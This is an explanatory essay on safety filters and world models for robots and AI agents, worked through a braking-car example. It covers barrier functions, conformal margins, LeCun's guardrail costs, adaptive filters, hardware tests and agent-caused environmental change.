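# Safety Filters and World Models When an AI Agent's Own Actions Change Its Environment

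## Safety filters, world models and how a model goes stale

A safety filter checks each action an automated agent proposes and replaces the action if it would lead to failure. Engineers fit safety filters to cars, drones and walking robots, often because the controller is a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully verify in advance. The filter needs a model of the world to predict an action's consequences, and it protects the system only as long as that model fits. The model can become outdated when roads get wet, motors wear out, or people behave differently around a machine once they are used to it. Control engineers have long experience with wet roads and worn motors, but much less with surroundings that change because of the agent's own actions. An AI agent that deals with people, institutions and other AI systems will be in such surroundings most of the time.

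Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary truck. A car that brakes at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The filter's model sets *a* to 8 m/s², which is about right for these brakes on a dry road, so the filter allows 25 m for stopping and lets the car keep its speed until it is that close. Then it rains, and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. Between 40 m and 25 m from the truck, the filter still lets the car continue at 20 m/s, although braking can no longer prevent a crash. When the filter intervenes at 25 m, the car brakes but still hits the truck at about 12 m/s.

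The arithmetic was correct, and the figure of 8 was accurate when the brakes were measured. This is a stale model, one that was accurate for the conditions it was fitted to but no longer is. Testing before deployment may not reveal the problem, because the filter could have passed ten thousand stopping tests on dry roads.

Here the model is one line of school physics. A robot that works from camera images needs something richer, and researchers increasingly train a neural network to supply it. The result is a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and a candidate action. In symbols:

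x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)

where x_t is the state at step *t* (for the car, its speed and its gap to the truck), u_t is the action and d_t is a disturbance. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a survey of the field, use the disturbance as a catch-all for whatever the model cannot predict, such as wind, motor wear or plain modelling error. Training is simple in outline. The network predicts the next state, the sensors report the real one, and the training procedure adjusts the network to shrink the difference. The network therefore reflects the conditions under which somebody collected the data.

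An agent can also use a world model to choose its actions. In model predictive control, a planner proposes a sequence of actions, the model predicts where the sequence leads, a cost function scores the predicted states, and the planner revises the sequence until the score stops improving. The agent carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result, and plans again. Replanning lets the method tolerate some error, since every cycle starts from a fresh observation. It barely helps the car on the wet road, because a car gathers hardly any evidence about its brakes when it isn't braking.

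### What the filter checks

A car that has not crashed may already be unable to avoid crashing. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering fails to match a bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the track, but it can no longer avoid leaving it. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, call this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control and illustrate it with a car that accelerates towards a traffic jam.

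The safe set contains every situation from which some course of action can still avoid failure permanently. For the braking car, these are the combinations of gap *d* and speed *v* for which d ≥ v²/(2a). This set is much smaller than the set of all situations in which the car has not hit anything, and its boundary depends on *a*. When *a* falls from 8 to 5, the real safe set shrinks, but the filter's copy stays the same.

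For anything more complicated than this car, the boundary is hard to find. The computation needed to find it numerically grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general systems at six. Most filters therefore use a smaller safe set that can be computed. Wabersich and colleagues sort the methods into reachability analysis (which traces all the trajectories a system could follow), control barrier functions (discussed below), and predictive filters (which plan a short way ahead at run time). All of them need a mathematical model of how the system evolves.

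Hsu and colleagues show that filters from all these families have the same three parts. The fallback policy is the behaviour the filter switches to when it needs to keep or restore safety, which for the car is full braking. The monitor tests whether the fallback policy would still work after each proposed action. The intervention rule determines what the filter does when the test fails. A crude rule hands control to the fallback policy, and a subtler one picks the safe action closest to what the controller proposed. Suppose the car is 30 m from the truck and the controller proposes to hold its speed for another half second. That would use up 10 m and leave 20 m, but full braking needs 25 m according to the model, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the car brakes.

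The survey's main theorem guarantees that if the fallback policy passes the monitor's test in the starting state, the filtered system never fails, whatever the controller proposes. The proof is a short induction. The monitor passes an action only if the fallback policy would still work from the next state, so the next step always has at least one acceptable action. The filter must keep the fallback policy available, even if it never uses it. Because the guarantee holds for any controller, engineers can let an untested neural network learn behind a good filter.

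The theorem assumes that the real system stays within what the model allows. Engineers call the conditions under which a system is supposed to work its operational design domain, and the guarantee no longer holds outside that domain. A designer who foresees rain can widen the domain. If the model lets the braking rate lie anywhere between 5 and 8 m/s² and the filter assumes the lowest rate, the car is safe on the wet road but keeps 15 m more distance than it needs on a dry one. Ice that allowed only 1 m/s² would call for 200 m, which few drivers would accept all year round. Roboticists speak of the "freezing robot" problem when a machine allows for so much bad behaviour around it that it barely moves.

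### Rationing the margin

A filter that waits for the last permissible metre and then brakes with full force satisfies the theorem and makes for an unpleasant ride. Control barrier functions smooth the approach. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside it. For the car, a natural choice is the spare stopping room, h = d − v²/(2a). The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

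h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x_t), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The agent may use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining margin in any one step. With 10 m of margin and γ = 0.5, at least 5 m must be left after the next step and at least 2.5 m after the one following. A margin that starts at zero or above can never turn negative, so the agent never leaves the safe set. A small γ makes the filter cautious, while γ = 1 lets the agent reach the edge of the safe set in one step.

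The inequality applies to *h* as the model computes it. For a car at 20 m/s and 30 m from the truck, the stale model gives h = 5 m when the true value is −10 m. The filter can then keep limiting how fast the car uses up its safety margin when there is no margin left.

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, measured the effect in a racing simulator. They added a barrier filter designed for a tyre friction coefficient of 1.05 to a learned driving policy, ran 60 laps at each filter setting, and then cut the friction to 0.6 without changing the filter's model. At the original friction, the policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps without the filter and in none with it, at every setting. At the lower friction, the filtered policy crashed in 10 laps and ran out of time in 2 more with the permissive setting (γ = 0.55), but finished all 60 with the cautious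 one (γ = 0.08). The cautious setting was about a second a lap slower at the original friction, 31.4 seconds against 30.4.

A generous margin can prevent crashes when the model is stale, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The cautious filter's certificate was just as invalid as the permissive one's, and it is unknown how much further the friction could have dropped before the cautious filter also failed to prevent a crash. Borquez and Fisac also tried a filter that becomes more cautious when the driving policy meets unfamiliar views, and it too finished all 60 laps, slightly faster. Its confidence monitor could not observe friction, but it reacted to the shape of the sharp corners, which happened to be where the tires lost grip.

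### Margins from past errors

A designer can set the safety margin, the extra distance or allowance that covers errors in the filter's predictions, from the model's past errors. In conformal prediction, the designer collects N calibration cases that were not used in training, scores each by the size of its prediction error, and chooses a tolerable miss rate α. The margin is the ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a miss rate of 5%, that is the 95th smallest. The rule assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling all 100 would make no statistical difference. If so, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside), so it falls within the margin with a probability of at least 95%. The method suits neural networks well because it needs no assumption about the shape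 of the error distribution.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a world model that predicts a vehicle's movements from camera images. The score is the largest scaled error anywhere along a predicted trajectory, so the margin becomes a tube that should contain the whole real trajectory. A shield then keeps only the parts of a plan from which the vehicle could still stop without any part of the tube violating a constraint. On a benchmark task of parking a tractor-trailer, the shield reduced the rate of unsafe runs from 34.4% to zero and raised the rate of successful parking from 60.4% to 82.3%.

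The guarantee is narrower than the results might suggest. Kim and colleagues point out that it does not cover all the candidate plans at once, but a planner compares many candidates and keeps the one that scores best. Applying the guarantee to the chosen plan requires assuming that selection has not made that plan unlike the calibration cases. The shield also assumes that obstacles do not move during the period it checks.

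Rain breaks exchangeability. Suppose 99 dry stops put the 95th smallest error at 1.5 m. In the rain, the filter then allows 26.5 m for a stop that takes 40 m, because its margin is based only on the errors the model made in dry conditions. Some robotics methods recalculate the margin as new errors come in, but the basic rule sets it only once.

### LeCun's guardrail costs

Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a prominent proposal for general AI agents that depends on a model in much the same way. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that plans its behaviour instead of reproducing trained responses. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an "actor" proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the results, and a cost module reduces each predicted state to a single number. The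 agent looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost. LeCun presents this as model predictive control in which the agent has learned the model and at least part of the cost function.

The cost has two components, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). TC is a trainable critic that estimates costs further in the future. IC, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, and neither training nor outside modification may change it. LeCun justifies this rule as protection against "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the fixed component includes damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. A fixed term like this, which penalises predicted violations of a safety condition, is a guardrail cost.

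LeCun has kept to the idea since. LeCun (2024) listed among the goals for such systems that they be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun named subservience to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with many low-level rules such as "Don't run people over". The slides for LeCun's April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), attach guardrail costs to the predicted states along a plan and a task cost to the final one. Brown University (2026) introduced LeCun as executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs, which describes its goal as agents that predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails".

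Today's language models acquire their restraint through training, and further training can erode it. A cost function that no learning process can change avoids this problem. LeCun also argues that an objective is more robust than a programmed behaviour, because the agent can find new ways to satisfy it "despite unexpected conditions and changes in the environment".

### What a fixed cost cannot fix

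That second argument holds only if the world model has kept up with the changes. The planner minimises a sum of guardrail cost terms G(ŝ_t), where ŝ_t is the state the world model predicts, but safety depends on G(s_t), where s_t is the state that actually occurs. Making G immutable does not reduce the difference between ŝ_t and s_t.

Suppose the car's guardrail cost is 1,000 for touching the truck and 0 otherwise, and the function is hardwired into a chip. The road is wet and the truck is 30 m away. The planner evaluates immediate braking, and the model predicts that the car will stop 5 m short of the truck, so the guardrail cost is 0. In reality, the car hits the truck at 10 m/s. The chip would correctly return 1,000 for that outcome, but too late to prevent the collision.

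Searching for the best plan tends to make this worse. The task cost rewards an early arrival, so the planner selects a plan that holds speed for 4 m more and brakes with a predicted 1 m to spare. Optimisation pushes plans towards the edge of what the model permits, where small errors matter most, and it favours candidates whose dangers the model underestimates. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this as exploitation of optimistic predictions, but warns against blaming the world model for every failure that follows. An accurate model does not help if the agent's objective leaves out a danger. If nobody wrote a rule about kitchen knives, predicting the knife's path perfectly does not make the plan safer. LeCun's immutable cost prevents training from eroding the rules, but missing rules and wrong predictions need other remedies.

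Long plans make the problem worse. LeCun favours world models called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict an abstract representation of the next state and leave out unpredictable detail. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much worse a plan can turn out than the best available one. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps and also depends on the model's prediction error in pretraining. Once conditions have moved away from the pretraining data, the limit can't be calculated from that error.

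The "guardrail" is also softer than the word implies, at least in the 2022 version. There the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of immutable terms, and a module called the configurator sets the weights to suit the task. Even with fixed weights, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a finite penalty. Kim and colleagues, whose planner runs on a JEPA model that also appears in LeCun's slides, note that finite penalties do not guarantee that a plan respects its constraints, and they use a shield that rejects plans instead. The words "subject to" in the recent statements suggest a hard limit of that kind. Gains on the task could not outweigh a hard limit, but the limit would still apply to predicted states.

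In LeCun's 2022 design, the agent can correct its world model by comparing the state it predicted with the one it then observes. In his 2026 slides, LeCun advises using reinforcement learning only when planning does not produce the predicted outcome, "to adjust the world model or the critic". This is sensible, but a guardrail cost in this architecture reads the model's internal representation of the world. If retraining changes that representation, the same fixed function may no longer pick out the same dangers. Somebody has to check that the guardrail still detects dangers such as touching the truck.

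If a model is corrected only after a prediction fails, the correction comes after the action that exposed the error. On the wet road, the first useful measurement of grip comes when the brakes are applied, and at 25 m from the truck that is too late. Braking briefly 100 m earlier, hard enough to reach the limit of the tyres' grip, would have given the same measurement with room to stop.

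## How robots' safety filters adapt when the dynamics drift

Adaptive safety filters rely on measurements like the one from an early brake test. They repeatedly compare the model's predictions with what happens and correct the model, the safety margin or both. Engineers developed them for exogenous drift, which is environmental change that the agent doesn't cause, such as a gust of wind, a heavier payload or a slippery road. A filter can also treat brake wear as exogenous because, although more braking causes more wear, the wear happens slowly enough to ignore the connection. These methods do not address how other drivers react to the car.

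### Narrowing a known range

For a braking rate somewhere between 5 and 8 m/s², the cautious filter assumes 5 and allows 40 m. An adaptive filter starts from the same assumption and then uses data. During the test the car brakes at full force, and its sensors report 7.8 m/s² with an error of at most 0.3. The true rate must be at least 7.5, and the designer already knew that it was at most 8. The filter now plans for 7.5 and allows 26.7 m. If â is the estimate and ε is the largest error it could still contain, the car may keep its speed as long as

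d ≥ v² / (2(â − ε)).

Before the test, â = 6.5 and ε = 1.5. After it, â = 7.75 and ε = 0.25.

Control engineers apply the same reasoning to barrier functions, which limit how much of its margin an agent may use up in one step. Taylor and Ames (2020) proposed adaptive control barrier functions, which include the unknown parameters in the barrier condition and require the condition to hold for every value in a known set. Lopez, Slotine and How then proposed robust adaptive barrier functions, which tighten the constraint to cover the largest remaining error and relax it as data rule values out. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) compares the two. The robust version removes jitter from the control signal, but both methods are more cautious when the initial range of parameter values is wider. Data can narrow that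 range only if the system moves in ways that reveal the parameters, so a car that never brakes stays at 40 m.

On ice that limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 66.7 m to stop. That deceleration is outside the assumed range, so the guarantee no longer holds. A filter that plans for the worst case in that range still allows only 40 m, so the car hits the truck at 12.6 m/s.

Drift within the range can also cause a crash. The standard method treats the unknown parameter as constant, so it works well when the brakes' strength is unknown but fixed, and is not enough when that strength changes. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA-CBF* that the set of admissible values shrinks as measurements accumulate and does not expand again when the dynamics change. Once a measurement has ruled out 5 m/s², for example, the filter no longer considers it. If the car tests its brakes on a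 dry road and then drives into rain, the filter allows 26.7 m for a stop that takes 40 m.

### Margins that follow the error

A filter can also leave the parameter unidentified and measure what the ignorance costs. In the design by Fisher and colleagues, a reference model simulates how the system ought to behave. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains so that the real system follows the simulated one, and the gap between them is the tracking error. The filter acts on the reference model. Whenever the real system is closer to the edge of the safe set than the simulated one, the filter keeps

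h(x_m) ≥ |h(x) − h(x_m)|,

where x is the real state, x_m is the simulated one and h is the barrier function. The real system's own margin h(x) then cannot fall below zero.

If the real car is 2 m closer to the truck than the simulated car, the filter makes the simulated car stop at least 2 m early. As the controller learns to press the brake pedal harder, the gap closes and the extra stopping margin disappears. Fisher and colleagues prove that the gap closes without any special test manoeuvres. The filter relies on the car following the simulation, regardless of why it does.

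The proof has two requirements that matter for the wet road. First, the safe set must be wider than the largest tracking error the initial uncertainty could cause. Otherwise, the filter may have to push the real system and the simulated one in opposite directions. Second, the controller must be able to apply as much force as it needs. Fisher and colleagues leave limits on actuator force to future work, but rain imposes such a limit by reducing grip. Once the tyres reach that limit, pressing the pedal harder does not close the gap between the real car and the simulated one.

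Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, derive an explicit margin for systems in which the strength of the actuators is uncertain as well. It is the sum of two parts:

(γL₁ + L₂‖A_m‖)·‖e‖ + L₂‖B‖Λ̄·(Θ̄ₓ‖x‖ + Θ̄ᵣ‖r‖).

Here e is the tracking error, x is the state, r is the command to the reference model, and γ sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. L₁ and L₂ bound how strongly the error affects the barrier function and its rate of change, while A_m and B describe the reference dynamics and the inputs. The part with e shrinks to zero as tracking improves. The other part contains bounds that the designer sets in advance for the actuators' strength (Λ̄) and the controller's parameter errors (Θ̄ₓ and Θ̄ᵣ). The filter therefore becomes less restrictive as it learns, but some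 restriction remains, and its size depends on those bounds.

### Learned corrections and banks of models

The effect of wind on a drone does not reduce to one unknown number. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, keep the engineers' model of the drone and train a small neural network on whatever that model leaves out:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + d̂(x),

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f and g come from the engineers' model, and d̂ is the network's estimate of the residual. Three processes run side by side. One retrains the network on recent flight data and delivers a new version about twice a second. Another measures the current version's errors on data that arrived after its training, and turns them into a margin D ten times a second. The controller runs at 100 Hz. It picks the action closest to the planned one that satisfies the barrier condition for every residual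 within D of the network's estimate.

The margin comes from a weighted form of conformal prediction that counts recent errors more than old ones. With a decay rate of 0.9 per step, an error counts about a third as much as one ten steps newer. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, who published the method in 2023, showed that coverage can still fall short by an amount that depends on how much the old errors differ statistically from the new one. Weighting reduces the effect of drift, but a sudden change can still leave the margin too small.

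AL-Sunni and colleagues train nothing during operation. They prepare a bank of candidate models in advance and rank them all at every step by their total squared prediction error E over the last W steps. The filter keeps every model *j* for which

E_j ≤ E_min + η,

and allows only actions that satisfy the barrier condition under all the models it has kept. With η = 0 it trusts the best-fitting model alone. With a very large η it keeps the whole bank and becomes an ordinary worst-case filter.

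Suppose the car's bank contains models with braking rates from 3 to 8 m/s² in steps of 0.5, and the window is five steps long. While the car brakes on a dry road, only the models at 7.5 and 8 might remain, so the filter allows 26.7 m for stopping. After five steps of braking in rain, the window no longer contains dry-road data, the filter includes the model at 5 again, and it allows 40 m. The bank can therefore include ice without making the car cautious during every dry stop. But when the car cruises, all the models make the same prediction and fit the data equally well. If η is above zero, the filter then keeps all of them, including the one for ice, and requires 66.7 m until the car next brakes.

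AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that any action that passes the filter satisfies the true barrier condition if the filter has kept at least one model that is no more optimistic than reality. They have no rule for choosing an η that ensures the filter keeps such a model, other than keeping the entire bank of models.

### Shields that infer hidden parameters

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for agents that learn by trial and error. Before deployment, the method trains a set of neural networks as basis functions g₁, …, g_k on data from many different conditions. During operation, a least-squares fit finds the coefficients b₁, …, b_k for which the sum of b_i·g_i(s, a) best reproduces the recent transitions, where s is the state and a the action. The agent's policy receives these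 coefficients as a compact description of the current conditions, so no network needs retraining.

In the car example, one basis function could represent braking at 8 m/s² and another braking at 5 m/s². A damp road that allows 6.5 m/s² is then half the first plus half the second. Ice, at 3 m/s², is −2/3 of the first plus 5/3 of the second, so the method can extrapolate to ice, provided that ice differs from a wet road only in degree.

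The shield then samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. An action's score is how far its predicted state is from violating the constraint, minus a margin for prediction error. The shield picks from the best of the actions with positive scores, or takes the least bad action if there are none. Adaptive conformal prediction sets the margin and adjusts it as new errors arrive. Under the accompanying theorem, the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where δ is the rate at which errors exceed the margin and ε̄ reflects how often the shield finds no safe action. Better prediction lowers δ but doesn't help when no safe action exists. With δ = 2% and ε̄ = 5%, the limit is 6.9%.

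### Tests on real robots

Pan and colleagues flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight past two obstacles while three fans blew air at 7.6 m/s. The filter had to keep the drone at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. The table shows averages over five flights.

| Filter | Time in violation | Average distance beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case filter without a learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
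| Robust adaptive barrier, wind effect proportional to position | 53.14% | 0.06 m |
| Robust adaptive barrier, constant wind effect | 53.01% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, first training after about 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, first training after about 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained in one stage | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained in two stages | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

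The robust adaptive filters were in violation more than half the time because the models they adapted assumed a simple form for the wind's effect, and the real wind did not have that form. The worst-case filter was the safest, but it flew about twice as far from the obstacles as it did in still air (0.13 m). The learned models mostly improved efficiency. The second stage of pre-training brought the drone 2 cm closer to the obstacles on average, but it also more than tripled the time in violation.

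The paper's theorem does not quite cover these flights, because on the hardware Pan and colleagues approximated the residual from differences between successive measurements. The margin that the theorem covers is much wider. In simulation, the version that learns online stayed 1.1 to 2.9 m from the obstacles on average with that margin, compared with 0.16 to 0.77 m with the approximate one.

AL-Sunni and colleagues used the same type of quadrotor with a bank of 250,000 models, one for each combination of sideways forces on a fine grid. The drone flew past an obstacle to a goal while a fan pushed it towards the obstacle. The adaptive filter kept it safe in all eight flights, while the same filter with a fixed model violated the constraint in six of eight. When hovering beside the obstacle, the drone crashed after about eight seconds with the fixed model, but hovered for more than twice as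 long without a violation with the adaptive filter. The adaptive filter also handled a payload swinging on a rope, and the sudden change when the experimenters cut the rope in flight.

They also used a bank of 10,000 tyre models to control a small race car. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, while the controller with a fixed model crashed in both conditions. AL-Sunni and colleagues attribute those crashes to the fixed model's excessive caution, which made the car swing wide and leave the track. All these hardware runs used η = 0, which relies only on the single best-fitting model. They are good evidence that the bank adapts quickly, but they did not test the multi-model filter that makes the method robust.

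Safety filters can also adapt to changing error in the robot's estimate of its own position. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) drove a tracked robot between obstacles on a raised concrete platform, using a camera and motion sensors to locate it. Their filter samples positions within the current uncertainty and sets its safety margin by how much its command would vary among them. It kept the robot safe, and the detour from the planned path lasted 16.6 seconds, compared with 35.8 seconds with a fixed margin. Without a margin, the robot fell off the platform. Another version varied its margin with the distance to the boundary but ignored the changing position error. It was safe in simulation, where the error stayed within constant bounds, but violated the safety constraint on the real robot.

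### What the simulations add

Simulations allow fairer comparisons, because every method can start from the same place. AL-Sunni and colleagues sent a simulated quadrotor with an unknown payload through five gates while the wind reversed abruptly three times. Each method had 26 random starts:

| Filter | Safe | Safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of 11,341 models | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive barrier | 88% | 88% |
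| Two filters that estimate the disturbance force | 69% and 62% | 62% each |
| Worst-case filter | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% |

The worst-case filter got a perfect safety score because the robot left the arena within 0.35 seconds and never returned. The comparison with the adaptive baselines is not entirely even, because the bank included the payload's effect on the controls and the baselines' models did not. Raising η from 0 to 0.05 did not change the success rate but increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm.

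Fisher and colleagues simulated a mass on a spring and damper of unknown strength, with a target path that ended inside a pillar. The adaptive and robust adaptive barriers both avoided the pillar, but the distance they kept from it depended on the width of the initial parameter range. The error-based filters came closer to the pillar as tracking improved. One of them made the control signal chatter at 100 updates a second, and using data to narrow the parameter range removed the chatter. Autenrieb and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flight in which two filters that ignored the mismatch between model and aircraft let the quadrotor hit the obstacle. Their own filter and both adaptive barriers prevented the collision, but the quadrotor flew less smoothly with the adaptive barriers.

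Kwon and colleagues tested their simulated robots outside the training range. The gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping parameters were between 0.3 and 1.7 in training, but between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5 in the tests, which also had more obstacles. Combined with a training objective that discourages risky actions, the shield gave one of the best balances of task reward and violations, even though the rival methods received the true parameters as inputs. But Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the training data cover extreme conditions poorly. The parameters also stayed fixed within each episode, so the experiment shows that a shield can infer unfamiliar conditions, but not that it can follow conditions that keep changing.

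### How adaptation itself can fail

An adaptive controller that is certain to track well eventually can still crash while it is adapting. In Neural Barriers, the version that began training after about 4 seconds of data violated the safety limit for almost four times as long as the version that waited for 20 seconds. It also went furthest past the limit, by about 12 cm on average, while the robust adaptive filters spent a long time in violation but exceeded the limit by only about 7 cm.

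A filter can allow for slow learning if there is a known limit on how fast conditions can change. If the braking rate falls by at most *r* per second and the estimate lags by τ seconds, the filter has to use a braking rate of â − ε − rτ. With the 7.5 m/s² from the brake test and a lag of 2 seconds, the filter must use 6.5 m/s² and allow 30.8 m to stop if the rate can fall by 0.5 m/s² each second. If the rate can fall by 2 m/s² each second, it must use 3.5 m/s² and allow 57.1 m. A filter that never learns and always uses the bottom of the range needs only 40 m, so the measurement no longer helps.

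Some changes leave the filter no time to learn. If the road turns wet when the car is 30 m from the truck and moving at 20 m/s, the car is suddenly outside the safe set, and even a perfect estimate of the new grip would not help. For systems in which an action affects safety only after a delay, the proof by AL-Sunni and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that the change itself does not make recovery impossible.

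Adaptation can also destabilise a system that a fixed controller would have kept steady. By the early 1980s, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable for any value of the unknown parameters, as long as the model had the right structure. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein examined that proviso in a series of papers, the best known from 1985. In their example, the designer's model is the simple system 2/(s + 1), which remains stable however large the feedback gain *k* becomes. The real system also contains a fast, well-damped component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which an engineer might reasonably leave out. With it, the system's stability depends on the polynomial

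s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k,

and the system is stable only if 31 × 259 > 229 + 458k, which means a gain below about 17. The adaptive rule adjusted the gain in response to the tracking error. A small persistent disturbance kept some error alive, so the gain drifted upwards until it passed the limit and the system went unstable. Engineers have since added precautions, such as pausing adaptation when the error is no larger than the noise, or confining the estimates to a preset range. Fisher and colleagues do the latter for their estimates of actuator strength.

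On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive flight controller broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Summaries of the accident board's findings usually attribute the initial loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, after an electrical disturbance had degraded the controls. The adaptive controller mattered mainly later, after the plane came out of a spin into a steep dive. An oscillation in the control system then kept the gains high when the thickening air required lower ones. The crash is weak evidence that adaptation caused the loss of control, but it does show an adaptive controller failing to readjust in an emergency.

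A filter may also find that no available action satisfies its constraints. In the gate simulation by AL-Sunni and colleagues, this happened before every collision they observed with the adaptive baselines, and the software then carried out the planner's original command unmodified. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, try to prevent this by testing the fallback manoeuvre in advance, which for their four-legged robot is coming to rest. Before each action, the filter simulates the stop and checks 20 future moments against 120 laser distance readings, for a total of 2,400 conditions. It also requires that the stop end in a state from which the robot can stay safe. The robot completed 73.3% and 76.7% of its runs on two real courses. Cinun and Hu varied the layout of obstacles but not the robot's dynamics, so they did not test how well the check works when stopping becomes harder.

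### Five conditions

The methods differ in what they estimate, but they all depend on roughly the same five conditions:

1. **Failure is measurable.** Sensors can determine how close the system is to failure, and a function such as *h* turns their readings into a number. Gaps, speeds and positions suit this well, and nobody has to argue about whether a drone is less than 1 m from a post.

2. **The unknown lies in a known class.** The designer can specify a range, a bank of models or a limit on how abruptly the residual varies, and reality falls inside it. More data will not repair a class that leaves out ice, unless the filter can recognise that nothing in the class fits and has a safe response ready.

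3. **Change is slower than learning.** The estimate catches up before the conditions have moved further than the margin covers. For sudden changes, the system must still be recoverable when the change arrives, and must stay so until the filter has adjusted.

4. **Errors show before harm.** Ordinary operation or a harmless test reveals that the model is wrong while there is still room to act. The car can test its brakes 100 m before the truck because a short test does no damage and uses the same brakes as the emergency stop.

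5. **The fallback stays safe.** Braking, hovering or coming to rest still works under the new conditions, and the filter can start it in time. Drift that weakens the fallback is especially dangerous, because it shrinks the safe set and removes the means of staying inside it.

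## Change that the agent itself causes

Other drivers respond to how a car behaves, whereas rain makes a road slippery whatever the car does. If a town fills with automated cars that brake whenever somebody pulls in front of them, local drivers will notice, and some will start pulling in front of them. The car's model of those drivers then becomes outdated, as its model of the road did in the rain, but this time the car's own behaviour is the cause. The adaptive filters described so far measure a change and adjust to it. Here the adjustment can cause another change, because a car that leaves a wider gap also leaves more room to cut in.

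### An exact definition

A world model can be written as P(s′|s,a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. In the standard framework, the Markov decision process, P is fixed. The policy affects which states the agent reaches, but not what a given action does in a given state.

Endogenous change is a change in how the environment responds that the agent's own actions, or the policy it runs, bring about. P then needs a subscript. The change is endogenous if two policies that the agent could have run over the same period would have left it facing different rules:

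P_π(s′|s,a) ≠ P_π′(s′|s,a) for at least one combination of s, a and s′.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind another vehicle, and holds its speed. In a town where automated cars have seldom yielded, the chance that a neighbour cuts in might be 5%. After a year of cars that always yield, it might be 24%. The state and the action are the same in both towns, and only the policy that ran beforehand differs. It doesn't matter whether anybody intended the change. (An agent with a reason to change people on purpose is a harder problem.)

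Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this kind of change endogenous non-stationarity. They define it as occurring when other actors adapt to a deployed policy, so that the transition probability P_π(s′|s,a) differs from P(s′|s,a) or the reward R_π(s,a) differs from R(s,a), where P and R describe the historical data. The reward condition covers scores that lose meaning once people respond to them. For example, a plagiarism detector's score is a weaker sign of plagiarism after students learn to evade the detector.

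For safety filters, the definition should be broader in one respect, since brakes that overheat can kill people without any other actor adapting. It should also be stricter about causes. A comparison between today's rule and the historical one can't separate what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway. The same difficulty affects the measure that Trivedi and colleagues propose for the damage:

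Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π).

J_train is the total reward the policy would earn under the historical rule, and J_deploy is the total under the rule that its deployment produces. Both totals give later rewards less weight. Suppose a shop agent would earn $100 a day from last year's customers but actually earns $80. If a recession would have cut earnings to $92 even without any customer response to the agent, then $8 of the shortfall is exogenous drift and $12 is the customers' response. Finding the $92 figure requires a comparison, such as a similar shop that runs a different policy.

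Trivedi and colleagues also argue that optimisation can undermine itself. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, this happens where

∇J_train(θ) · ∇J_deploy(θ) < 0,

so that the adjustment that most improves results on historical data makes results in deployment worse. The proof splits the effect of an adjustment into a direct gain and a loss through other actors' reactions. Say that a slightly more aggressive policy earns 3 more if nobody reacts, and that each unit of adaptation by others costs the agent 2. If the policy provokes one unit of adaptation, the agent still gains 1. If it provokes two units, the agent loses 1.

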